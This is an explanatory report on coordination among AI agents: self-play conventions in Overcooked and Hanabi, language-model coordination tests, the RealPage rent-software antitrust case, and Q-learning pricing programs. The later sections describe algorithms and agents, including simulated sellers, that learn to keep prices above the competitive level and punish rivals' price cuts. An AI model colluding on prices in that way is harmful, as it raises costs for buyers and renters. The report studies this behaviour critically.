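Before training, a robot picks a side at random. By chance it soon starts to favor one side slightly, say by choosing left 51% of the time. Its partner is a copy with the same preference, so left now earns 0.51 on average and right earns 0.49. Training strengthens the preference until the robot always keeps left. In another training run, the robot may favor right at the start and end up always keeping right.

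Each robot scores a perfect 1 with its own copies. Two robots from separate runs either always pass or always collide, and such pairs average 0.5, no better than chance. A developer who saw only the self-play score could not tell that the robot would collide with half of the robots from other runs.

### Overcooked with human partners

Self-play had produced champion programs in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's unexpected mistake only makes winning easier. But a partner's unexpected move in a cooperative game hurts both players. Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it.

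Researchers recorded people playing together in five simulated kitchens and trained two models to imitate them. Some agents trained with one of these models as a partner, and the other model stood in for a person in the tests. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves. With the stand-in, they struggled to match even a model that only imitated people, and did much worse than the agents that had trained with an imitation model. Training three agents together as a population did not solve the problem.

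A study with 60 people found the same pattern, though less strongly. The agents trained with an imitation did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suggest the gap was smaller because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them.

Some of those habits resembled the corridor convention. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with a human partner until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, they stood waiting for soup from the top one.

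### Hanabi with other agents

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, paired separately trained agents to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to tell each other the colour or number of cards, and can score up to 25 points by building five stacks in order.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. The 12 agents for each method differed in network design and in random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. The table shows their average scores.

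| Training method | With itself | With the other 11 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they can't be used to tell which agents can play with strangers. One self-play agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another training run took the hint to mean "play your second card". Pricing algorithms that have learned to keep prices high together can also fail to do so with an unfamiliar rival, which benefits buyers.

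Training agents to also predict whether a card was playable raised cross-play scores more than other-play alone did. The prediction task encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards instead of on private codes.

### How other-play removes arbitrary conventions

Other-play changes self-play so that agents no longer earn reward from private conventions during training. Hu and colleagues explain it with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They earn a reward only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

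1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, meaning the ways to relabel it that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Here the nine 1-point levers are interchangeable. In Hanabi the colours are.
2. In every training game, each copy sees the game under its own random relabelling. One copy's "third lever" may be the other's "seventh".
3. A convention such as "always pull the third lever" now succeeds only one time in nine and earns 0.11 on average.
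4. The 0.9 lever looks the same under every relabelling. Both copies can find it every time, so the agent learns to pull it.

Let J(a, b) be the average reward when strategies a and b play together. Let π₁ and π₂ be the agent's strategies in the two seats, and let φ be a relabelling drawn at random. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ. Hu and colleagues proved that this average equals the score when each player chooses at random among the equivalent versions of its strategy. Other-play therefore trains agents as if they were strangers who cannot agree on a version.

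In the corridor, left and right are the only options and are interchangeable, so other-play cannot average more than 0.5. People solve that problem with a traffic rule. Other-play removes only the conventions that the listed symmetries cover. One Hanabi agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same however the colours are relabelled.

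Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents whose training differed from its own only in the random seed. Cross-play between such similar agents is therefore a much easier test than play with a stranger.

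*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) went further by training agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so that the agents don't read coded meanings into those moves. In three-player Hanabi, other-play agents scored 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 with separately trained agents. Off-belief agents scored lower with themselves (20.52) but higher with separately trained agents (20.41).

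### Ad hoc teamwork

Other-play works best when the partner's designer uses it too. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing with a self-play agent that pulls a different one. Ad hoc teamwork is the broader problem of cooperating with many kinds of unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on a strategy beforehand. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed it as a challenge to the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). A typical example is a robot that joins an existing football team. The robot can usually study its teammates while they play, whereas the agents in Hu's experiments had fixed strategies and no time to learn.

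Large language models can play a new game from a written description, without thousands of practice rounds against themselves. Models from different developers have also learned from much of the same text, which might give them shared conventions.

### Language models that can talk to each other

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each agent saw only about half of the squares, and both had to agree on every move. They could talk freely in ordinary language. Pairs that reached the goal scored 1, and the others scored lower the farther from it they stopped.

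Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse when working with a copy of themselves than when working alone with the same information. Two copies of xAI's Grok 3 got lost because, despite having the same weights, one gave positions as row and column and the other read them as column and row.

Pairs from different developers gave mixed results:

- **Worse than copies.** Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other.
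- **Between the two.** In most pairs, the stronger model's score with its own copy was the upper limit.
- **Slightly better than copies.** Claude Sonnet 4 paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1 scored above the same-model pairs, but within the margin of error.

The order of speaking also mattered. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 opened, it defined a coordinate system, which GPT-4.1 mini then followed. When GPT-4.1 mini opened vaguely, o3 partly copied its style. A deployer can fix much of this by specifying the coordinate system.

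In Hanabi, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) also found no collapse in mixed teams of language models. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, these teams scored between the weaker and the stronger model's own teams, whereas self-play agents fell from 24 points to 2.5 when paired with strangers. The language models started from a lower level, however, with the best averaging about 15 points, while experienced people score above 20. All the agents also used the same harness, which agents from independent companies probably would not.

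### Language models that cannot talk

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) compares agents paired with copies of themselves and agents paired with strangers. In one game, Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light that Bob sees, but they have never agreed what it means. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees the pair a total of 5. Either player can also quit for a small reward.

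The codes "light on means cat" and "light on means dog" work equally well if both players use the same one. Two strangers who each pick a code at random score 0 on average, so removing the wall is the better choice.

Hayler and colleagues asked five models, each from a different developer, to write programs that could play both roles. They then compared one program playing both roles, two programs that the same model had written separately, and two programs by different models. The table gives averages over the five models.

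| Game | One program in both roles | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog (safe score 5) | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Similar game over ten rounds (safe score 50) | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi with altered rewards (safe score 8) | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Narrow Tunnel (loses a point per turn) | −11.47 | −24.20 | −21.83 |

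Mixed pairs did far worse than copies in the first two games, but just as well in the altered Tiny Hanabi. They also matched copies, within the margin of error, in Narrow Tunnel. Being alike doesn't help in that game, because two agents have to pass each other and one must give way. Hayler and colleagues mention a video of two Waymo robotaxis that hesitated at a narrow passage because each was trying to yield to the other.

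The results for individual models in Cat & Dog are more worrying for a developer that tests only its own copies.

| Model | Two programs by this model | Paired with other models' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Gemini and GPT were nearly perfect when paired with themselves and did worst with strangers. Google or OpenAI could have run many separate copies of their models and found nothing wrong. Anthropic would have noticed the problem at once, because Claude's programs disagreed even with each other. The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so the exact figures could easily change.

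The models could also play move by move instead of writing a program. In one such game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, reasoned that "there is no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" but chose "light on means cat". GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that the natural meaning was "dog".

Telling the players that their partner was a copy worsened the results. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of games without this information but in only about 5% with it, even though its copies had no consistent signal to rely on. The outcome depends on the game. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies that knew they faced a copy did well in most two-player games, especially those that only required both to choose the same action, but much worse in larger teams.

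### Whether a common language closes the gap

The training text that language models share helps them coordinate when a game's wording points every model to the same answer. In the altered Tiny Hanabi, the models independently matched action A to card 1 and action C to card 2, following alphabetical and numerical order. Agents trained by other-play could not use that order and would have settled for the safe 8 points. Mixed pairs of language models also did as well as human players in a game of giving and guessing hints about cards. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, different models trying to match each other did better than people.

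Wording can also suggest two conflicting answers. In Cat & Dog, some programs paired "cat", which comes before "dog" alphabetically, with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". In German the order is reversed, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Translating the rules into German, or calling the signals red and blue, changed how often some models removed the wall, although the rewards stayed the same.

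A game's wording can also lead models away from the highest reward. In the original Tiny Hanabi, the best strategy matches A to card 2, against the usual order, but some models followed the usual order. In another game, one lever gave a slightly higher reward than the rest, and a different lever had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher reward.

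More capable models don't reliably do better. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in none of its games at low reasoning effort and in 74% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in 6% to 11%, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### A shared written rule

Hayler and colleagues then added a short text to every agent's prompt telling it to avoid any signal that agents could swap for an equivalent one. In Cat & Dog, every pairing of four models from different developers now earned the safe 5 points in every game, and the average score for programs written by different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46.

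The rule has a drawback similar to that of off-belief learning. It lowered the mixed score in the altered Tiny Hanabi from 9.53 to 7.10, because agents gave up an alphabetical convention that already worked. In the ten-round game, when agents played move by move, copies of GPT-5.2 had earned 83 points and copies of Grok 4.1 Fast had earned 96 by working out a signal during the game. With the rule, copies of both models took the safe 50 points instead.

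A deployer can add such a text to its own agent in minutes, but the benefit depends on the partner's deployer doing the same. The operator of a shared service could require all deployers to add it.

### What a score among copies measures

A high score among copies reflects both skill at the task and conventions the copies share. Also testing with separate runs of the same model exposes some arbitrary conventions, as it did for Claude, but not those the model follows every time, as with Gemini and GPT. Copies are therefore a poor substitute for another developer's agents. Rewording or translating the task is another easy check, because a strategy that changes with the wording probably rests on a convention.

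Testing with rivals' models is also feasible, at least in small games. Like Emergence AI, Hayler and colleagues needed no developer's cooperation to combine the models. But they gave every model the same simple harness, while rival companies' deployed agents would each have their own.

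## Rent-setting software shared by competing landlords

Game-playing agents from separate training runs often fail to coordinate because each run settles on its own conventions. Competitors that buy pricing software from the same supplier don't have this problem, because one company designs how the software responds for all of them. The clearest example is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to many of the largest apartment landlords in the United States.

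The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. Their amended complaint (Department of Justice, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2025) draws on RealPage's internal documents and testimony from landlords' staff. RealPage called the claims "devoid of merit" (Fortune, 2024) and later settled the federal case without a trial. The following account of the software is therefore the plaintiffs' version.

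The allegations centre on AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and its predecessor, YieldStar, which landlords used for about 3 million apartments. Neither is a language model. AIRM combines statistical models of supply and demand with fixed rules. But a landlord could let the software apply its own recommendations, in which case it worked much like an agent.

### What landlords supplied

Each client gave RealPage private data, which the company updated every night. The data covered the rent on each signed lease after discounts, lease length, renewals, and visits and applications from prospective tenants. Rivals can usually look up advertised rents, but not what tenants pay or what a landlord offers them to renew.

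RealPage also collected data from landlords that did not use its pricing software, so a landlord that set its rents by hand could still be supplying data to the software its competitors used. RealPage's contracts for its other building-management programs let it use those clients' records too, which brought the total to more than 16 million apartments. Its staff also made over 50,000 calls a month to ask landlords about rents, discounts and occupancy.

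Landlords knew about the data exchange. A manager at Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, testified that competing clients agreed to share their data with RealPage in a single pool.

### From data to a recommended rent

According to the Department of Justice, AIRM turned these data into rents in five steps:

1. Three or four times a year, RealPage trained its models on millions of leases and applications from many landlords. It then used the same learned parameters for clients across the country.
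2. For each group of similar apartments in a building, the software identified nearby buildings with similar layouts and rents. Leases at these peer buildings gave it a market minimum and a market maximum.
3. Every night it forecast how many apartments the building would lease and compared the forecast with actual leasing. If the two differed, it recommended a new rent. It also did so when the peers' rents moved, even if the building's own supply and demand were in balance.
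4. To decide how far the rent should move, it estimated how many leases the landlord would gain or lose at each possible rent. The estimate used data from the building, its peers and sometimes a "surrogate", a similar building whose records stood in for missing history.
5. After the landlord had chosen a rent for the group, the software priced each apartment and each length of lease. It charged more for leases that would end when many other apartments were due to become free. Under a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, competitors' expiring leases counted as well.

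Some of these rules favored higher rents. The software never recommended a rent below the market minimum, but it could recommend one above the market maximum. The adjustment for lease length could raise a rent but not lower it. If every building in a peer group had followed the recommendations, the lowest rent in the group could hardly have fallen, however weak demand became.

### Accepting or refusing the advice

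Each morning a property manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. The manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to refuse them one at a time, giving a business reason for each. A RealPage adviser usually reviewed the refusals and took disagreements to the manager's supervisor.

Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations. By default it accepted changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, and a landlord could alter these limits or switch the feature off. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant clients to switch it on with limits of 0%, at which it did nothing. The adviser then only had to persuade the client to widen the limits.

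RealPage defended its software by saying it helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions", in a statement quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. The acceptance figures give this some support, since landlords set rents for new leases within 1% of the recommendation only 40% to 50% of the time between January 2017 and June 2023.

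The Department answers that nearly 60% of rents were within 2.5% of the software's recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because rents seldom change much from one day to the next. A manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would often have been within 5% of the recommendation. The rate of agreement means little without an estimate of how often rents would have matched the recommendations anyway, and the same is true when two AI models give the same answer.

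The fifth step gives the Department a better argument. The software used competitors' data to price individual apartments even after a manager had rejected its recommendation, so a landlord that rejected every recommendation would still have charged rents that depended partly on its rivals' private records.

### How one supplier can raise rents for competitors

A supplier can raise prices without passing any message between its clients, and a simple example shows how. Two landlords own similar buildings. The number of leases that each one signs is

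270 − 0.10 × (its own rent) + 0.02 × (the other landlord's rent).

If one landlord raises its rent by $10, it loses one lease and the other landlord gains a fifth of a lease. Costs are assumed to be zero for simplicity.

| Situation | Rent | Leases | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each landlord sets its own best rent | $1,500 | 150 | $225,000 |
| One program maximises their combined revenue | $1,688 | 135 | $227,800 |
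| One landlord refuses the advice and undercuts | $1,519 | 152 | $230,700 |
| The other landlord still follows the advice | $1,688 | 132 | $222,100 |

A program that maximises the combined revenue of both buildings sets a higher rent than a landlord acting alone would, because it doesn't treat a tenant who moves from one building to the other as a loss. Tenants pay 12.5% more and the number of leases falls by a tenth, while the landlords earn only about 1% more.

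The third row shows why it matters how easily clients can refuse the advice. When one landlord follows it, the other does better by charging less, and if both undercut, rents drift back towards $1,500. A supplier that wanted to keep rents at $1,688 would need clients to keep following its advice, which is why the Department paid so much attention to the advisers and to automatic acceptance.

The program could also reach $1,688 without anyone intending it. Suppose the two rents have always moved together in the program's data. Whenever both rise by $10, each landlord loses only 0.8 of a lease, because some tenants who leave one building move to the other. A program that treats this as the effect of one landlord's own increase will underestimate how sensitive tenants are to rent. It will then recommend $1,688 to each landlord, even though it is designed to maximise that landlord's revenue alone.

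Software that tracked rivals' rents separately would avoid this mistake. But a rule that moves a building's rent whenever its peers' rents move, as in the third step, produces the kind of data that causes it. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds more generally that sellers who set prices from a wrong model of demand can end up with prices above the competitive level. Its tests include a realistic model of the US rental market.

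Human clients can also coordinate on a supplier's advice without talking to each other. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025), people played competing sellers who chose how much to sell and could not communicate. They settled around an algorithm's biased recommendation and kept to it. The experiment had a known end date, and its market was more like a few competing start-ups than a city's landlords, but it suggests that a recommendation can serve as a signal even when everyone is free to ignore it.

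### Who agreed with whom

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, applies to agreements. The law is harder to apply when competing landlords share a software supplier, because each landlord signs a contract with the supplier but not with the other landlords.

Lawyers call such arrangements hub-and-spoke. The supplier is the hub, and its separate contracts with competitors are the spokes. The rim, which is harder to prove, is an understanding among the competitors that each will go along because the others will. Buying the same product as a rival does not by itself create a rim, and neither does knowing that the rival has bought it, although that knowledge makes an understanding easier to reach.

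The complaint contains evidence of a rim, meaning an agreement among the landlords themselves. Landlords asked RealPage which of their neighbours used its software. RealPage told clients that "a rising tide raises all ships", and one of its executives said that if enough landlords used the software they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". At a RealPage user meeting in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords spent about fifteen minutes telling each other their plans for renewals and discounts. A representative of the landlord Willow Bridge then wrote, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation? :)".

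The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, describes two kinds of unlawful agreement: agreements among landlords to share private data through RealPage, and agreements between each landlord and RealPage to use software that both knew would align rents. The Department argued that the individual contracts, taken together, harmed renters. This theory comes closest to a case in which competitors simply use the same AI model, because it looks at the combined effect of separate contracts, but it still depends on clients knowing what the software was for.

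The direct contacts between landlords also make the software's effect harder to isolate. Property managers phoned competitors to ask about rents, and landlords swapped figures in shared online documents. These exchanges might have produced some of the alignment in rents even without the software.

### What the evidence on rents can show

RealPage told possible clients that its software could help them outperform competitors by 2% to 7%. This is weak evidence of collusion, since a landlord can beat its competitors by pricing better than they do, and landlords that all change their rents together can't all outperform one another.

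The complaint also includes more relevant evidence. One landlord reported raising rents by more than 25% within eleven months of adopting YieldStar, and said that it had brought its competitors' rents up too. In 2020 a RealPage executive noticed that rents at neighbouring buildings using YieldStar were following "eerily similar" paths. But rents in the same neighbourhood would move together to some extent anyway, because the landlords face the same booms and slumps.

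Good pricing software can raise rents in a boom by spotting demand sooner, without any coordination. The economists Calder-Wang and Kim studied the problem of distinguishing coordinated prices from efficient ones in the US apartment market. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) cites their work among studies that link pricing algorithms to higher and more synchronised prices, and calls the evidence suggestive.

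Vacancies help to separate the two explanations. Software that only matched rents to demand should cut them promptly in a slump and fill apartments, whereas software that weakened competition should leave more apartments empty, as in the example, where a tenth of the leases disappear. The complaint describes a building that had too many vacancies in 2023 while its peers were cutting rents. AIRM kept recommending increases, and a RealPage executive explained that a lower rent would not attract many more tenants. A program that underestimated tenants' sensitivity to rent would give the same result, but the explanation could also have been true of that building. One building cannot settle the question, and a better test would compare vacancies and rents between similar cities where many landlords use the software and where few do.

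Coordination requires a large enough share of the local market, and RealPage may have had that share in some places. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used its software for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to the Charlotte television station WSOC-TV.

### The federal settlement

In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement that distinguishes between data the software uses when it recommends a rent for a particular building (runtime use) and data used beforehand to train its model (training use). For an AI agent, the equivalent distinction is between the text in its context and its weights.

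| Feature | What the Department alleged | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors' private data at runtime | The software used it every night | RealPage may not use it, with narrow exceptions |
| Private data in training | Training drew on many landlords' leases | Data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Rents in training | Models learned from rents that tenants paid | Only one model, which predicts renewals, may use them |
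| Local detail in training | RealPage trained on property-level leases | Three existing models may distinguish states but nothing smaller; new models may not distinguish even states |
| Limits on recommendations | A hard floor and a soft ceiling | Rents may go as far below the floor as above the ceiling, by a percentage the landlord sets |
| Automatic acceptance | RealPage pushed clients to use it widely | Each landlord sets its own limits |

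One exception covers new buildings. If a building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable property, RealPage may borrow another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same borrowed data for competing buildings in one area. The company may also make limited use of survey data it gathered before 30 September 2024.

RealPage may no longer reward landlords for accepting recommendations, survey them for private data, or lead discussions of pricing strategy at its meetings. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the Department can extend that period by up to 18 months. Government staff may inspect the software's code. The settlement lasts seven years but can end after four.

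These terms restrict the data and loosen the rules that kept rents up, but competing landlords can still use the same models. RealPage said the terms "bless the legality" of changes it had already made or planned, according to Common Dreams. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, objected, "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!"

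The two-landlord example supports part of Hepner's objection. A program that uses only advertised rents can still make the mistake that leads to $1,688 if those rents move together. But private data made RealPage's software more precise and assured landlords that their competitors were following similar advice. Removing that data should weaken coordination, though nobody yet knows by how much.

### The position at the end of 2026

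A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no penalty to the federal government and admitted no wrongdoing.

Landlords have faced stricter terms than RealPage. Greystar paid $7 million to several states and agreed not to use RealPage to set rents. In July 2026 the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. According to the Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge may not use outside pricing software trained on other landlords' data, or combine data from the different owners whose buildings it manages. It also may not agree with a competing manager to use the same product. RealPage's own settlement still allows it to train its software on many landlords' older data, so AIRM would apparently not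 meet Willow Bridge's terms.

In October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements with renters who had accused dozens of landlords of fixing rents through RealPage, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. A ruling in the same litigation that July allowed the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia to seek fines and court orders, but not damages on behalf of residents whose claims the private settlements cover, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

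Other cases remain open. RealPage argues that its federal settlement leaves nothing for the states in the North Carolina case to pursue, and the states disagree. A judge in the District of Columbia cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the city's suit, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

### How far the landlords resembled copies of one model

RealPage's clients were much like a group of copies of one AI model. They used the same learned parameters, so their buildings responded similarly to changes in the market. Each building had its own data, as each copy of a model has its own instructions, but the data overlapped. Competing buildings could appear in each other's peer groups or borrow data from the same surrogate, and one of the largest landlords used surrogates at more than 80% of its properties.

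RealPage was also better placed than most AI developers to test what happens when many clients use the same software. It had the models, many of its clients' settings and detailed records of the market they shared, so it could have simulated what would happen to a city's rents if every client accepted its advice. However, it had little reason to treat higher rents as a failure, because its customers were landlords, not renters. Anthropic counted collusion among its simulated sellers as a problem, whereas RealPage advertised to landlords that they would all benefit. A developer's ability to test copies of its own model protects outsiders only if someone checks whether outsiders are harmed.

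RealPage could observe the system and also change it, by retraining the models for all its clients at once or altering the software's inputs. When one client asked why its building had peers more than 100 miles away, RealPage answered that without them the building would be at the top of its market, making it harder for AIRM to recommend increases. A landlord could adjust its own settings or leave, but could not change how its competitors' software worked. This central control also made the remedy simpler, because a settlement with one company changed the software for every client.

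The comparison with RealPage is weaker when competing sellers use a general-purpose AI model. The developer often doesn't know which customers use the model to set prices, and it doesn't need to combine their private data. Two sellers' agents can share weights without either seeing the other's costs, sales or discounts, whereas RealPage's software used competitors' records by design.

Rules about private data would therefore do less to stop agents from keeping prices high in such a market, because agents can also follow one another's public prices, as Anthropic's simulated sellers did.

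## Pricing algorithms that learn separately

Competing sellers can also end up with high prices without sharing a software supplier. Each seller runs its own program, which learns by trial and error what prices earn the most, and the programs affect one another only through the prices they charge. In simulations, such programs have learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. Economists disagree about why this happens and whether it would happen in a real market.

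### How Q-learning sets a price

Most of this research uses Q-learning, a simple method for learning from rewards. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a simulated market with two sellers. Each seller's program chose from 15 prices and remembered what both sellers had charged in the previous period.

There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices (15 × 15), so each program kept a table with 225 rows and 15 columns. Each cell held a Q-value, an estimate of the total present and future profit from charging that column's price after that row's pair of prices. In every period, the program went through four steps:

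1. It found the row for the prices that both sellers had just charged.
2. It usually charged the price with the highest Q-value in that row, but sometimes it experimented by picking a price at random. It experimented almost all the time at first and hardly ever at the end.
3. It observed its profit and the rival's new price, which determined the next row.
4. It updated the one cell it had used: new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next row).

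Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much a future profit counts compared with one today. Suppose the old value is 5.0, the profit is 0.3 and the best value in the next row is 5.2. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new value is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 4.94), or about 5.04. Because the formula includes the best value in the next row, a program can learn that a price cut raises profit now but lowers it later.

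The programs knew nothing about the market in advance and had no instruction to cooperate.

### How high the prices went

Calvano and colleagues let two programs play each other until neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. They ran 1,000 such sessions for each combination of learning speed and rate of experimentation. To compare the results, they used the profit gain:

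Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The competitive profit is what each seller earns when both set their best price given the other's price. The monopoly profit is what each would earn if one owner set both prices. A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means full collusion.

In Calvano and colleagues' main market, where each item costs 1 to supply, the demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47 and a profit of 0.223 per seller. A monopolist would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 per product. If each seller earns 0.320, then Δ = 0.097/0.114, or about 85%. The algorithms averaged this Δ in the setting the researchers studied most closely, with profits more than 40% above the competitive level. Across all settings, Δ ranged from 70% to 90%.

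The two programs used the same method and settings, but both ended up charging the same constant price in only 28% of the sessions. In the rest, they settled on different prices or moved through a repeating cycle of prices.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. Economists usually use the term only for sellers that keep prices high because a price cut would provoke a costly response. Calvano and colleagues tested for collusion by removing the conditions it needs. When they gave future profits little weight (δ = 0.35), Δ fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the limited choice of prices. Programs with no memory of past prices also charged close to competitive prices.

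### What happened after a price cut

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. If both sellers charge 1.78, one of the most common outcomes, a seller that cuts to about 1.60 earns roughly 10% more in that period, according to the demand formula. In the period after the forced cut, the rival cut its own price to about 1.54 on average, whatever the size of the first cut. Both programs then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases they returned to the old level after five to seven periods.

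The seller that cut its price lost 3% to 4% of its total discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues call the rival's response a punishment. They also point out that after small cuts, both prices fell below the level of the first cut before recovering, which would not happen if the system were simply drifting back to its resting point.

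The permanent price war that textbook models of collusion often assume never appeared. This is probably because programs that experiment will sooner or later cut a price by accident, and a permanent war would then leave both stuck with low prices.

The programs also kept prices high when the sellers' costs differed. Δ fell from 85% with equal costs to 76% when one seller's cost was cut to half the other's, and to 71% when it was cut to a quarter. The seller with the higher costs received a disproportionately large share of the gain. Adding sellers lowered Δ more, to 64% with three and 56% with four.

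### The time it takes to learn

In a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. If each period were 15 minutes, the interval at which Amazon's own tool can update prices, settling would take about 24 years. The seller would also lose money on random prices during much of that time.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that profits started to rise long before the programs had settled, and that a company would train its software in a simulation first. Q-learning is also slow by design, because it updates one cell of its table at a time and learns nothing about neighbouring prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tests more advanced algorithms in the same simulated market. In some runs, these algorithms learned collusive pricing much faster, and each seller's strategy was the best available reply to the other's.

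### How much depends on the algorithm's design

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared asynchronous pricing programs, which learn only from the price they charged, with synchronous ones, which also calculate what they would have earned at every other price. In their simple market, synchronous learning could lead to competitive prices and asynchronous learning to prices close to the monopoly level. According to an earlier working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, the high prices arise when the programs give no weight to future profits, so a threat of later punishment cannot explain them.

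Outdated estimates can keep prices high. Suppose both sellers charge a high price, and one of them last tried a lower price when its rival was charging even less. That seller estimates that the lower price earns little, so it doesn't try it again, even though it would now be more profitable. A synchronous program would work out that undercutting is profitable and cut its price, but only if the seller can estimate how many customers each price would attract.

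In a reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues attribute the difference to how the programs experiment. Their programs try prices at random, while those of Asker and colleagues explore mechanically. Calvano and colleagues argue that asynchronous programs do learn collusive strategies when they explore at random.

Buyers pay too much in either case, but the cause affects how long the high prices are likely to last. If the programs have simply learned badly, a seller can gain by switching to better software, and competition may return. If a price cut really would provoke a response, no seller has a reason to switch. A wrong model of demand can also lead to high prices without any learned threats, as in the example of the two landlords. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* finds that this does not require the sellers' programs to be exactly synchronised.

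### Strategies that fail with a new rival

Pricing software that a company trains in advance will meet rivals that it did not train with. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) simulated this in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. They trained many pairs of Q-learning programs, which reached profit gains of 70% to 87%. They then took one program from each of two pairs, switched off the learning and put them in a market together. The two pairs differed only in the random numbers used in training, yet profits fell to the competitive level on average and did not recover. When the new rival also had different costs from the old one, the profit gain fell by an average of 72%.

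Each program had learned to respond to one particular partner. Two pairs that had settled on the same high price could react quite differently to a price cut, so a program from one pair responded wrongly to the moves of a program from the other. Self-play agents in the card game Hanabi fail with partners they did not train with for the same reason.

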